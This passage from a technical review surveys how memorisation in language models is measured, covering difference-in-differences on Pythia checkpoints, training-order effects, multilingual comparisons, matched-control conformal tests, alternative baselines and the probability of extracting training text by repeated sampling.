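$$\hat\tau_{g,c}=\big(\bar Y_c^{\,\text{trained}}-\bar Y_{g-1}^{\,\text{trained}}\big)-\big(\bar Y_c^{\,\text{held-out}}-\bar Y_{g-1}^{\,\text{held-out}}\big)$$

One of the method's two assumptions, parallel trends, is that if the model had not trained on the group, the group's average score would have changed by the same amount as the average score of the held-out sequences. This holds on average if the training sequences are chosen at random. The assumption also allows the groups to start with different average scores. This matters for Pythia because Lesci and colleagues used models trained on data with near-duplicates removed, while the held-out data still contained them.

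When the groups start at different levels, parallel trends can hold for one score and fail for another. General progress might raise every true token's log-probability by the same amount in both groups, but accuracy would rise more in the group with more true tokens that were nearly as probable as the model's top prediction. Some of the disagreement between scores could therefore come from the method.

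No anticipation means that a sequence has no effect on a model before the model trains on it. This is safe to assume during a single pass through the data, because the model's weights cannot depend on batches it has not yet processed. It is harder to justify during a second pass, because the model has already trained on the same documents.

### Why the method reduces noise

Some texts are much harder to predict than others, so the average score of a small group depends heavily on which sequences it contains. Subtracting each sequence's score at an earlier checkpoint removes most of this variation, because a text that was hard at one checkpoint is usually still hard at the next.

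Suppose scores have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in both groups, and a sequence's scores before and after have a correlation of $\rho$. For $n$ trained and $m$ held-out sequences, the variances of the simple difference and of difference-in-differences are

$$\sigma^2\Big(\frac1n+\frac1m\Big)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2\Big(\frac1n+\frac1m\Big)$$

Difference-in-differences therefore has lower variance than the simple difference whenever $\rho$ is above 0.5. With 100 trained sequences, 2,000 held-out ones and a standard deviation of 800 nats, the simple difference has a standard error of 82 nats, which is too large to detect an effect of 30 nats. If $\rho$ is 0.99, difference-in-differences has a standard error of 12 nats.

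The correlation will usually fall as further training changes the model. If it drops from 0.99 to 0.97, the standard error rises by 70%. A lasting effect is therefore harder to detect than an immediate one of the same size.

### The Pythia experiment

Lesci and colleagues used Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They left out the 2.8-billion-parameter model because its checkpoints did not seem to match the published order of the training data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, later found strong evidence that this model had trained on the wrong version of the data, the one with duplicates.

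The public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so Lesci and colleagues treated everything a model trained on between two checkpoints as one group. Each group contains about a million sequences. They sampled 100 from each group by choosing ten batches at random and ten sequences from each batch, which gave 14,300 training sequences of 2,049 tokens. They added 2,000 sequences from the validation set. Their main results cover the first pass through the data, which ended around step 95,000 of 143,000.

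That first pass alone includes 4,560 pairs of a group and a checkpoint at or after its training. Testing each pair at the usual 5% level would produce about 230 false positives if there were no memorisation. Lesci and colleagues instead used simultaneous confidence intervals, which are wide enough to cover all the estimates together. This protects against false positives but makes small effects more likely to go undetected.

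### What log-likelihood showed

Immediate memorisation is the effect at the first checkpoint after the model trains on a group. It was stronger early in training than late and followed the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights. In Pythia, the learning rate rises briefly at the start and then declines. The first checkpoint can come up to 1,000 steps after the model trains on a sequence, so the model may already have lost part of the effect by then.

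Larger models memorised more and retained what they had memorised for longer. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, had no statistically significant memorisation after the first checkpoint. In the other models, the average effect declined and then levelled off about 25,000 steps after training on the group.

At the end of the first pass, the groups the model had trained on last were the most memorised. For many earlier groups, the effect was no longer significant. Lesci and colleagues interpret this as forgetting, although the larger standard errors at longer distances may also have hidden small effects.

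The early groups had the strongest immediate effects, but the late groups had the strongest effects at the end. Lesci and colleagues suggest that the learning rate explains both results, because large steps early in training store more of each batch and overwrite more of what the model learned from earlier batches, while small steps do less of both. They did not vary the learning rate, so this remains a hypothesis.

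The pattern of memorisation across groups and checkpoints was similar in models of different sizes. The 410-million-parameter model's results were a good guide to those of the 12-billion-parameter model, but the results of the two smallest models were less useful.

Predicting which individual sequences a larger model will reproduce is harder than predicting averages over groups of sequences. In *Emergent and Predictable Memorization*, Biderman and colleagues found that the 12-billion-parameter model reproduced 94% of the sequences that the 410-million-parameter model reproduced exactly. But these made up only 40% of all the sequences the larger model reproduced. This is compatible with the result for group averages, because here each sequence must pass a strict test on its own.

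### The same models under three scores

Lesci and colleagues repeated the analysis with average rank and token accuracy. For the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy mostly failed to detect immediate memorisation, while average rank and log-likelihood detected more of it. Someone who measured only accuracy could conclude that this model barely memorises a sequence, even just after training on it.

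The result fits the argument that accuracy rises only when the true token becomes more probable than every other token. Average rank's success is more surprising, since a few rare words can dominate the average. Difference-in-differences may have helped, because a rare name ranked around 10,000 at both checkpoints largely cancels out.

They prefer log-likelihood because it shows whether training has made a token more likely, even if the model would still not generate it. They see a use for accuracy in testing whether a model would generate a particular sequence when prompted with part of it, which is closer to extraction. However, a high average accuracy alone does not guarantee that the model would generate the sequence.

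The comparison covers one family of models trained on mostly English text. Lesci and colleagues report the results as maps that colour only statistically significant estimates, and they give no table of effect sizes or standard errors. Such maps can exaggerate the difference between scores. If an effect had to exceed four standard errors to be significant, a score whose effects were all 4.5 standard errors would fill the map, while one whose effects were all 3.5 would leave it blank.

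The three scores also have different units, so a fair comparison would require dividing each estimate by its standard error. The maps support ranking accuracy as the least sensitive score, but they don't establish how much more sensitive the other two are.

### Following the same sequences through training

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) compared loss, token accuracy and exact generation on the same sequences. They selected 64 sequences that the final Pythia model was supposed to reproduce exactly, generating the next 32 tokens when given 32 tokens. Half occurred more than five times in the training data, and the rest occurred five times or fewer. They also selected 64 sequences that had similar numbers of copies but that the final model could not reproduce.

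In the 1-billion-parameter model, the average loss on memorised sequences had diverged from that on the comparison sequences by step 256 for frequent sequences and by step 1,000 for rarer ones. By step 10,000, the model's top prediction was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised sequences, almost double the share in the comparison groups. Eichin and colleagues conclude that exact generation lags behind a more gradual process that token-level scores can track. A lag is expected because, at 80% accuracy, the model still gets about six of every 32 tokens wrong on average.

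The early separation in loss is weaker evidence of memorisation. If a sequence occurs five times at random points in 143,000 steps, the chance that the model has seen it by step 1,000 is about 3%. So the model had probably not yet seen most of the rarer sequences when their loss separated from the comparison group's. Unless it had trained on near-copies of them, these sequences were simply easier to predict than the comparison group. Difference-in-differences would have subtracted this initial advantage.

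Eichin and colleagues took their memorised sequences from the list published by the *Emergent and Predictable Memorization* team, but 10% to 20% of these sequences, depending on the model, failed the exact test when they reran it. Only a small share of the tokens were wrong. The researchers suspect the cause was tiny numerical differences between their hardware and software and the original team's, which can swap the order of two nearly tied tokens.

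*Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) follows individual strings during fine-tuning and reports that the point at which memorisation of a string begins depends on the measure used. It found this in English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Bengali text, but compared only three strings in each language.

### Does training order matter?

The finding that models remember recent data best contradicts *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which found that training order made little difference to memorisation. The Pythia team had also expected models to memorise later data more.

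They tested whether the model, given the first 32 tokens of each training sequence, generated the next 32 exactly. They then divided the data into batches of 512 sequences in training order and counted the memorised ones in each. If a sequence's position makes no difference and sequences are memorised independently, these counts should follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how often random events occur at a constant rate. In a plot for the 12-billion-parameter model, the observed counts fit this distribution very closely.

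Lesci and colleagues suspect that the different scores and statistical methods explain the disagreement. The statistical methods alone could explain much of it. A plot of this kind compares how often each count occurs, regardless of when, so shuffling the batches would not change it. A trend over training would appear only as a slightly wider spread of counts.

A trend in memorisation over the course of training can be very hard to see in the variance of the counts per batch. The 12-billion-parameter model reproduced about 1.6% of its training sequences, or 8.3 per batch. If the true rate rose steadily from 7.5 per batch at the start of training to 9.1 at the end, the variance of the counts would be only about 3% higher than with a constant rate. Yet the second half of the data would contain over 100,000 more memorised sequences than the first, which a simple count would reveal.

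Repeated text may also have hidden an effect of training order. A sequence with hundreds of copies spread throughout the data has no single position in training, and Eichin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such sequences account for most exact memorisation in Pythia. Removing near-duplicates reduces this problem but may not eliminate it, because shorter repeated passages can remain.

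The coarseness of the score alone is a less convincing explanation. *LLM360* (2023) describes a similar test on Amber-7B, which scored each sequence by the share of 32 greedily generated tokens that matched the training text. The developers sampled 1,000 sequences from each of 360 consecutive portions of the data and compared the average scores. At every checkpoint they examined, Amber had memorised the most recent data much better than earlier data. A score based on generated text can therefore detect an effect of training order if researchers average it over sequences from the same part of training.

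Kuditipudi and colleagues measured the effect with log-likelihood, by correlating a sequence's position in training with its log-likelihood under the trained model. They used up to a million 64-token sequences for each of several Pythia and OLMo models. Later sequences tended to have higher log-likelihoods, but the correlations were usually between 0.001 and 0.1. A correlation of 0.01 would be about ten standard errors from zero with a million sequences, but only about one standard error from zero with the 9,500 training sequences that Lesci and colleagues sampled from the first pass.

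Comparing two models makes it unlikely that the correlation between log-likelihood and training order is a coincidence. Log-likelihoods under the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on deduplicated data clearly correlated with that model's training order. Log-likelihoods under a related model, trained on nearly the same data in a different order, showed almost no correlation with the first model's order. Kuditipudi and colleagues also improved their test by subtracting the log-likelihood under such an independent model, and then needed only a tenth as many sequences. Like difference-in-differences, the subtraction removes variation that arises because some texts are harder to predict than others.

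In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of new models, choosing at random which texts to insert and how often. In six models with 1 billion parameters each, they varied when during training the texts appeared. The models could forget texts that appeared only early in training. Because the researchers controlled the timing, this result does not depend on the parallel-trends assumption.

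The disagreement now seems largely settled. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), led by the same researcher as the original Pythia study, says that better methods have confirmed the team's initial hypothesis. It adds that recency is not the only factor, because other work has found models most receptive to new text about 10–20% of the way through training.

The original Pythia paper recommended placing sensitive text early in training, so that developers could notice any memorisation before training finished. Lesci and colleagues and Wei and colleagues also recommend early placement, but their reason is that the model then has time to forget the text.

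### Four measures in 95 languages

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Path*, compared exact, approximate and likelihood-based measures on models trained on many languages. They sampled up to 50,000 passages per language from mC4, a large collection of web text, and scored the last 15 tokens of each passage given the tokens before them. They measured the share of these suffixes that the model reproduced exactly and their average log-likelihood. For approximate matches, they used BLEU, which counts short runs of words shared with the original, and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of shared words in the same order.

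For three models from the mGPT family, they report how the measures change as the prefix grows from 35 to 135 tokens.

| Model | Exact generation | Suffix log-likelihood | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT-101 | 0.22% → 0.56% | −44.4 → −40.9 | 3.2 → 3.9 | 9.8 → 10.1 |
| mGPT-1.3B | 0.31% → 0.32% | −33.7 → −31.1 | 4.1 → 3.5 | 5.7 → 4.8 |
| mGPT-13B | 1.01% → 1.56% | −32.2 → −29.5 | 7.1 → 8.6 | 7.6 → 8.4 |

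All four measures increase for mGPT-101 and mGPT-13B. For mGPT-1.3B, log-likelihood improves by 2.6 nats, exact generation hardly changes and both approximate measures get worse. In mT5-small, which fills in missing pieces of text, exact generation rises from 0.15% to 0.25% between the two longest settings, while log-likelihood falls from −56.9 to −61.3.

One reason for such disagreements is that an average log-likelihood mostly reflects typical suffixes, while exact generation depends on the few that the model predicts best. If the logarithms are natural, an average of −29.5 corresponds to a probability of about one in 6.5 trillion, yet mGPT-13B reproduces 1.56% of the suffixes exactly. A typical suffix can become thousands of times more probable and still be very unlikely to be generated, and the suffixes the model predicts best can become more probable while the average falls.

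Which languages appear most affected also depends on the measure. Luo and colleagues correlated each measure with the amount of training data per language. A positive number in the table means models memorised more in languages with more data.

| Model | Exact generation | Suffix log-likelihood | BLEU | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT-101 | −0.13 | −0.36 | −0.23 | −0.06 |
| mGPT-1.3B | 0.22 | −0.39 | −0.18 | 0.42 |
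| mGPT-13B | 0.18 | −0.39 | −0.21 | 0.40 |
| mT5-base | −0.12 | 0.48 | n/a | n/a |

For the two larger mGPT models, exact generation and ROUGE-L suggest more memorisation in languages with more data, while log-likelihood and BLEU suggest less. For mT5-base, exact generation suggests less memorisation in languages with more data, while log-likelihood suggests more.

Luo and colleagues argue that the relationship is clearer when they compare only similar languages. Their graph-based correlation measures whether, in each pair of languages that a model represents similarly, the one with more training data also has the higher memorisation score. All four measures give negative correlations for all three mGPT models, so the models tend to memorise more in the languages with less data. The correlations vary widely in strength, and for mGPT-13B they range from −0.04 with ROUGE-L to −0.78 with log-likelihood.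 The result also depends on how similar two languages must be to count as a pair. Luo and colleagues chose this threshold separately for each model, but they report that the trends hold across a range of thresholds.

Tokenisation could explain part of the strong result for log-likelihood. Tokenizers often split words from languages with little data into more pieces, and the later pieces of a word are usually easy to predict. Fifteen tokens then cover less text and can have a higher log-likelihood without any memorisation. Luo and colleagues had no models trained without the passages and did not compare the scores with those of held-out text, so their likelihood results cannot separate memorisation from differences in how predictable the languages are.

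## Separating memorisation from ordinary predictability

A model that writes out the numbers from 1 to 1,000 may have learned to count without ever training on that list, as *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* points out. Every measure described so far would still make the list look memorised, because nearly all its true tokens rank first, its log-likelihood per token is close to zero, and greedy decoding reproduces it without error. Forms, legal notices and other texts that follow a template cause the same problem to a lesser degree.

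In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues found that many of their model's high-likelihood passages were runs of consecutive numbers or repetitions of a phrase such as "I love you". To filter these out, they kept only passages whose likelihood was unexpectedly high given a smaller model's score or the passage's size after standard compression. In an informal check, Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B also readily continues repeated nonsense, such as "green pizza telescope green pizza telescope".

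The prompt can also reveal the answer. Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model tuned to follow instructions, to repeat the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia articles. It repeated 70.1% of 3,000 openings from its training data and 70.6% of 3,000 openings written after its training data ended. Anyone who tested only the training texts could have mistaken the 70.1% for an extraction rate.

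*Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024) counts a text as memorised if a computer search finds a shorter prompt that makes the model produce it. Cooper and colleagues ran a slightly modified version of this test on Llama 2 13B and found a 14-token prompt for a famous 17-token quotation from an ice hockey player. But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. That prompt contained some of the remark's own words.

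### When a baseline of zero is reasonable

Lesci and colleagues point out that treating exact generation as proof of memorisation assumes a baseline of zero, meaning that the model would have failed the test without training on the text. This assumption would be unreasonable for the other scores. A baseline log-likelihood of zero would mean that the model was certain of every token without training on the text, and any competent model has a token accuracy well above zero on text it has never seen. Exact generation is different because greedy decoding gives only one continuation of a prefix, and Lesci and colleagues argue that the chance of this being a particular long and complex string approaches zero.

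Results from Cooper and colleagues show how long a string has to be before reproducing it suggests memorisation. They tested OLMo 2 32B, the base version of the same model, on Wikipedia passages written after its training data ended. Given a 50-token prefix, it correctly predicted the next token for 58% of the passages, the next ten tokens for 1.8% and the next 50 for 0.02%.

A baseline of zero is therefore a good approximation for 50 tokens of ordinary prose, but not for ten. However, a 50-token sequence of consecutive numbers has a baseline close to one. So does a software licence with a thousand copies in the training data, because the model would still reproduce it if any one copy were missing.

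### Comparing with texts the model has not seen

Researchers can measure the baseline instead of assuming it. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (July 2026), Cooper and colleagues do this with what they call matched comparisons. They score candidates, the texts they suspect a model of memorising, alongside controls, comparable texts that were not in its training data. Controls should have the same source, format and length as the candidates, and researchers must use the same prompting, decoding and scoring for both. A text with a close variant in the training data cannot be a control.

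They then apply a conformal test, which uses only the candidate's position among the control scores. With $N$ controls, the p-value of a candidate $s$ is

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\big|\{i:\ \text{score}(w_i)\ge\text{score}(s)\}\big|}{N+1}$$

where $w_1,\dots,w_N$ are the controls. A small value means that few or no controls score as high as the candidate.

Suppose there are 5,000 controls and the researcher accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If three controls score at least as high as the candidate, its p-value is 4/5,001, or 0.08%, and the researcher can claim that the model has memorised it. If five do, the p-value is 6/5,001, or 0.12%, and the researcher makes no claim. The threshold is therefore the fifth-highest control score, which the candidate has to beat. The smallest possible p-value is 1/5,001, so a false-positive rate below 0.02% would require more controls.

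The test is valid because an unseen text of the same kind as the controls would be equally likely to take any of the 5,001 places in the ranking, so its chance of placing in the top five would be 5/5,001. This holds however the scores are distributed, so the test works equally well with log-likelihood, token accuracy or average rank with its sign reversed. Exposure uses the same idea, ranking a canary among canaries that were not in the training data. Random selection makes the comparison fair for canaries, but for natural text the researcher has to argue that the controls are comparable.

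The 0.1% false-positive rate is an average over all the sets of controls the researcher could have drawn. For 95% of such sets, the threshold's actual rate lies between 0.03% and 0.21%. The 0.1% also applies to each candidate separately, so a researcher who tests 10,000 unseen texts should expect about ten false claims of memorisation. A candidate that misses the threshold may still be memorised, and another prompt or score might have revealed this.

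Prompts that reveal the answer raise the control scores as much as the candidate scores. The threshold therefore rises too, and few candidates pass, so the test needs no separate rule to exclude these prompts.

### Ten tokens against fifty

For their main experiment, Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in OLMo 2's training data, dated between January 2021 and December 2023. As controls, they used 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. Each prefix had 50 tokens, and each suffix had 10 or 50.

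| | 10-token suffix | 50-token suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced by greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Threshold on generation probability for a false-positive rate of 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above this threshold, minus 0.1% | 1.06% | 2.64% |

At ten tokens, the false-positive floor is about 24% of the rate for training passages. So about a quarter of the apparent extractions are what one would expect without memorisation, though the comparison does not show which ones. At 50 tokens, the floor comes from a single control, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff.

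Greedy decoding either reproduces a suffix or doesn't, so it allows only one threshold. It reproduced 91 of the 5,000 ten-token controls, which gives every training suffix it reproduced a p-value of 92/5,001, or 1.84%. All other training suffixes have a p-value of 1. A researcher who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% can't get it by raising the threshold, because no score is higher than a successful reproduction.

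Generation probability, by contrast, can take any value between 0 and 1, so a researcher can raise the threshold until only the desired share of controls exceeds it. Cooper and colleagues calculated this probability for top-*k* sampling with *k* = 40. Many ten-token controls were so predictable that the threshold had to be 0.95, an average of 99.5% per token. Controls of 50 tokens rarely had a high probability, so a threshold of about one in 110,000 was enough, an average of 79% per token.

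When both false-positive rates are 0.1%, 50-token suffixes reveal 2.5 times as much memorisation as ten-token suffixes. Greedy decoding seems to show the opposite, with 5.7 percentage points at ten tokens and 0.7 at 50 after the floor is subtracted, but those two figures have very different false-positive rates. The continuous score also detects far more memorisation at 50 tokens than greedy decoding does, with about 137 passages above the threshold compared with 37 reproduced.

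Some controls may contain text that the model trained on, which leads researchers to underestimate memorisation. Cooper and colleagues found older text in 12 of their 5,000 controls. With the threshold set at the highest control score, which gives the strictest possible false-positive rate, removing those 12 controls raised the measured memorisation from 0.44% to 3.06%.

The other flaw is that controls may be harder to predict than the candidates would have been without memorisation, which makes the threshold too low. This is a concern here because the two groups differ in date. An article about an event in 2024 contains names and facts that appeared nowhere in the training data, while an article from 2022 may repeat facts from hundreds of news reports the model was trained on. Part of the gap between the groups could then reflect general knowledge of recent events rather than memory of particular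 Wikipedia passages.

### Thresholds for whole books

A single book has no population of similar texts to sample from, so Cooper and colleagues paired each of four books in Llama 3.1's training data with a book the same author published after the training cutoff. They scored every 50-token suffix in both books, with heavy overlap between suffixes. They then took the highest score in the newer book, rounded up to the next power of ten, as the threshold for the older one.

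| Book in the training data | Newer book | Threshold, 70B model | Threshold, 8B model | Share of older book above threshold, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻²² | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻³¹ | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻³⁶ | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | 10⁻²⁶ | almost none |

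A generation probability as low as 10⁻²¹ can be evidence of memorisation. Over 50 tokens, it corresponds to an average of 38% per token, and no suffix of the newer book's own prose had a higher probability. Much of the text above these thresholds is memorised but too improbable for anyone to extract by sampling.

Quotations in the newer books are a problem because a single well-known passage can set the threshold for the entire comparison. *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes *The Hunger Games* and Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model has certainly encountered. Cooper and colleagues used an AI model to help search the web for the highest-scoring passages, checked each match by hand and removed the passages that came from older sources. They left the older books unchanged.

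These thresholds are less reliable than those for Wikipedia. Each is the maximum from one book, so it depends on that book's length and most predictable sentence, and it has no associated false-positive rate. For *We Were Eight Years in Power*, the thresholds for the two model sizes differ by a factor of a trillion. The conclusions are more reliable than the thresholds, because 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code*, 46.4% of *The Hunger Games* and 28.4% of *We Were Eight Years in Power* remain above a threshold 100,000 times higher. *Killer Instinct* is a useful check, because only one of its suffixes passed even though the book was in the training data.

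Some texts have no good controls. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so a researcher would have to use other recent mysteries or general prose. Cooper and colleagues accept such looser comparisons if researchers report them as such. They also applied the highest of the four thresholds, 10⁻²¹, to all the books.

### Other baselines

A German speaker needs less rote learning than an English speaker to recite a paragraph of German. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* uses this comparison to argue that a measure of memorisation should discount whatever a model could predict from knowing the language. Its measure, contextual memorisation, compares the model's loss on a text with the lowest loss that a model trained without the text reaches at any point in training:

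$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=\frac{L^{*}_{\text{without}}(x)-L_{\text{with}}(x)}{L^{*}_{\text{without}}(x)}$$

Memorisation begins when this value becomes positive. The paper's version of counterfactual memorisation has the same form but uses the other model's loss at the same stage of training instead of its lowest loss.

Suppose that after three passes through the data, a model trained on a text has a loss of 2.2 on it, and a second model trained without that text has a loss of 2.5. The second model's loss on the text later falls to 2.0, then rises to 2.6 by the tenth pass as the model overfits its other texts. By then, the first model's loss is 1.0. Counterfactual memorisation is 12% after three passes and 62% after ten. Contextual memorisation has not begun after three passes, because the first model's loss of 2.2 is still above 2.0, the second model's lowest loss. After ten passes, it is 50%. Contextual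 memorisation can never exceed counterfactual memorisation, because the second model's lowest loss is never higher than its current loss.

The paper compared the measures by training Mistral-7B on an artificial language with known grammar rules. Judged by a fixed loss threshold, the model memorised the most frequent of three test strings first, after six passes, and the rarest last, after 12. The counterfactual and contextual measures reversed this order. Frequent strings share more of their grammar with other strings, so the model could predict them well without training on them. With a fixed threshold, even the order of memorisation can therefore be wrong.

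The drawback is that each text requires another training run. The paper avoids this by using unseen strings of the same frequency instead, which is easy in an artificial language but harder in natural text.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a baseline that needs no further training. They count a suffix $s$ with prefix $p$ as memorised if

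$$P(s\mid p)>m\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{P(s\mid p)}{P(s)}>n$$

Here $P(s)$ is the average probability of the suffix after randomly chosen prefixes from the training data (5,000 prefixes in their main experiments). If "John Doe" is likely after "The murder was committed by" but also fairly likely after many other prefixes, the ratio is low and the name does not count as memorised. For each model, they set $n$ to the average ratio for texts known to be easy to predict.

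To validate the ratio, they trained small GPT-2 models on Wikipedia text with and without each of 50 sequences. The ratio's correlation with counterfactual memorisation was 0.71. In the largest LLaMA and OPT models they tested, 55% to 90% of the sequences that passed the first condition failed the second. The share was highest for four-token names. Even among 50-token suffixes from sequences that occurred only once in the training data, about 40% failed.

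The ratio identifies suffixes that are common everywhere, but not those that are easy to predict from their own prefix. The numbers from 501 to 520 are very unlikely after a random prefix and almost certain after "498, 499, 500", so their ratio would be enormous even though the model only has to count. Setting $n$ from easy texts only partly corrects this, because some easy texts will exceed the average. The estimate of $P(s)$ is also unreliable. If only one prefix in 100,000 makes a suffix likely, a sample of 5,000 will usually contain no such prefix, so the estimate will be too low and the ratio too high.

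One published example, "Leon Jaworski" after "special prosecutor", has a ratio of 3, which is hard to explain. If the name also met the first condition, a probability above 1%, its average probability after random prefixes would have to be at least one in 300, which seems far too high.

Lifted accuracy, a model's accuracy on famous texts minus its accuracy on obscure ones, is simpler but noisy. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* uses 37 famous texts and only four obscure ones, with 100 test positions per text at each prefix length. At an accuracy of about 40%, the sampling error is 0.8 percentage points for the famous-text average and 2.4 for the obscure-text baseline, so subtracting the baseline roughly triples the error. The paper acknowledges that the subtraction can weaken the signal and keeps both the raw and lifted scores.

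A different approach is to sort texts after the model has reproduced them. *Guess or Recall?* (Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier, AAAI 2026) examines training sequences for which Pythia models, given a 32-token prefix, generate the next 32 tokens exactly. It labels a sequence as guessed if the sequence counts upwards, repeats a template or has a suffix that largely overlaps with its prefix, and as recalled otherwise. The guessed sequences include drawing commands in which only the numbers change from line to line, and the recalled ones include part of a news article with 783 copies in the training data.

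They then tested whether the labels correspond to different processes inside the model. They trained small image-recognition networks to distinguish guessed, recalled and non-memorised sequences using the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The networks scored at least 89% for each group on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. With an earlier four-group scheme, the score for the worst group was only 65%. Lower layers of the model mattered most for guessed sequences and the top layers for recalled ones.

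Dentan and colleagues conclude that the model guesses a significant proportion of extractable sequences. The attention patterns support separating these sequences from the rest, but they don't show that a model would have reproduced them without training on them. Repetitive text necessarily produces repetitive attention patterns, even when the model has memorised it. Scoring similar drawing commands that the model had never seen would be a more direct test.

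### Is extraction evidence of memorisation?

Some researchers consider extraction unreliable evidence of memorisation. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* that a model can complete a text word for word even if the text was not in its training data. Tiwari and colleagues cite this work to support their view that models often reproduce training text by generalising from related patterns. Morris and colleagues make a similar argument about extraction in their study of model capacity.

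Cooper and colleagues reply that neither Liu's team nor Morris's removed near-copies of training data from the texts they treated as unseen. A model that completes such a text may have memorised the near-copy. They also argue that one unreliable test does not discredit tests that have a proper baseline. Finally, they address the objection that a model which samples at random can produce any text by luck. They answer that luck is not a plausible explanation when a model needs many orders of magnitude fewer attempts to produce a passage than to produce comparable unseen text.

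They are equally critical of studies that claim too much. For example, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) counts any match of five or more consecutive words as evidence of extraction and has no matched controls. The two sides therefore largely agree about short matches.

They differ mainly on near-copies. Suppose a software licence appears in the training data in hundreds of slightly different versions, and a model reproduces a version that occurred only once. Cooper and colleagues count this as memorisation because the model has stored the content. Under the prior-aware ratio it may not count, because the text is common, and counterfactual memorisation of that version would be close to zero.

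This could explain why about 40% of the 50-token suffixes that Tiwari and colleagues tested from sequences occurring only once look like common text, while the false-positive floor for 50-token Wikipedia suffixes is only about 5% of the extraction rate. The two studies also used different models, texts and thresholds, so the figures do not contradict each other. Training a second model without the text or any of its near-copies would show whether the first had stored the wording or could work it out from general patterns, but this is rarely affordable for large models.

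## Measuring the risk that text can be extracted

A model can memorise a passage but be so unlikely to generate it that no user will ever see it. Someone worried about a leaked phone number or a copied novel therefore needs to know how likely the model is to output the text.

Developers who report extraction risk usually give the rate of greedy exact generation. Hayes and colleagues cite the reports on Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 3 models as examples. The test takes little compute, involves no randomness, requires no threshold, and gives a result that is easy to interpret. If a suffix passes, anyone who gives the model the prefix and decodes greedily will get the suffix. But many services sample their output, users can often choose the settings, and anyone can submit the same prompt again.

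### From one attempt to many

In the Pythia 12B example from Hayes and colleagues, greedy decoding missed the true suffix because one of its tokens ranked second, although the suffix as a whole was more probable than the continuation greedy decoding produced. Under top-*k* sampling with *k* = 40, the model had a 16.2% chance of generating the true suffix.

In another example, the training text was a short encyclopaedia entry on a Japanese handball player who competed in the 1988 Olympics. Greedy decoding reproduced the entry with the year changed to 1984. The correct version had a generation probability of 9.1%.

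Suppose one attempt produces the suffix with probability $p$. The attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of at least one success is therefore $1-(1-p)^n$. For this to reach a chosen level $q$, the number of attempts must satisfy

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

With $p$ = 0.162, each attempt fails with probability 0.838. Four attempts give a 51% chance of at least one success, and 17 give a 95% chance. The table compares this suffix with suffix A under plain sampling and with a suffix whose generation probability is exactly 0.1%. In suffix A, from the earlier example, all 50 true tokens rank first, each with a probability of 0.9.

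| Suffix | Generation probability | Greedy decoding | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B example | 16.2% | fails | 4 | 17 |
| Suffix A | 0.5% | succeeds | 135 | 580 |
| Suffix at 0.1% | 0.1% | may do either | 693 | 2,995 |

Greedy decoding fails to produce the suffix that a user would get most easily by sampling. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula by drawing 1,000 continuations from Pythia 6.9B for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and the observed success rates matched the calculated ones.

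They recommend no particular values of $n$ and $q$ because suitable values depend on the text. A high chance of extracting a stock phrase would bother few people, but even a small chance may be too much for a card number, since a thief can check each candidate and needs only one that works.

### How the rates compare

Hayes and colleagues compared greedy and repeated sampling on 10,000 Enron emails from the Pile. With greedy sampling, the extraction rate was 0.76% for Pythia 1B, 1.3% for Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% for Pythia 12B. With top-*k* sampling and as many attempts as necessary, the rate rose to at most 9.04% for Pythia 2.8B and 16.07% for Pythia 12B.

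They conclude that greedy decoding underestimates extraction more for larger models. This is true in percentage points, since the maximum exceeds the greedy rate by 7.7 points for the smaller model and 13 for the larger. But the proportional underestimate is smaller for the larger model, where the maximum is only about five times the greedy rate, compared with seven times for the smaller model.

The maximum is also a poor measure of risk. Given unlimited attempts, every suffix with a probability above zero eventually appears, so the maximum is the share of suffixes whose true tokens all rank in the top 40. If sampling were not limited to the top 40 tokens, the maximum would be 100%, even for text the model had never seen.

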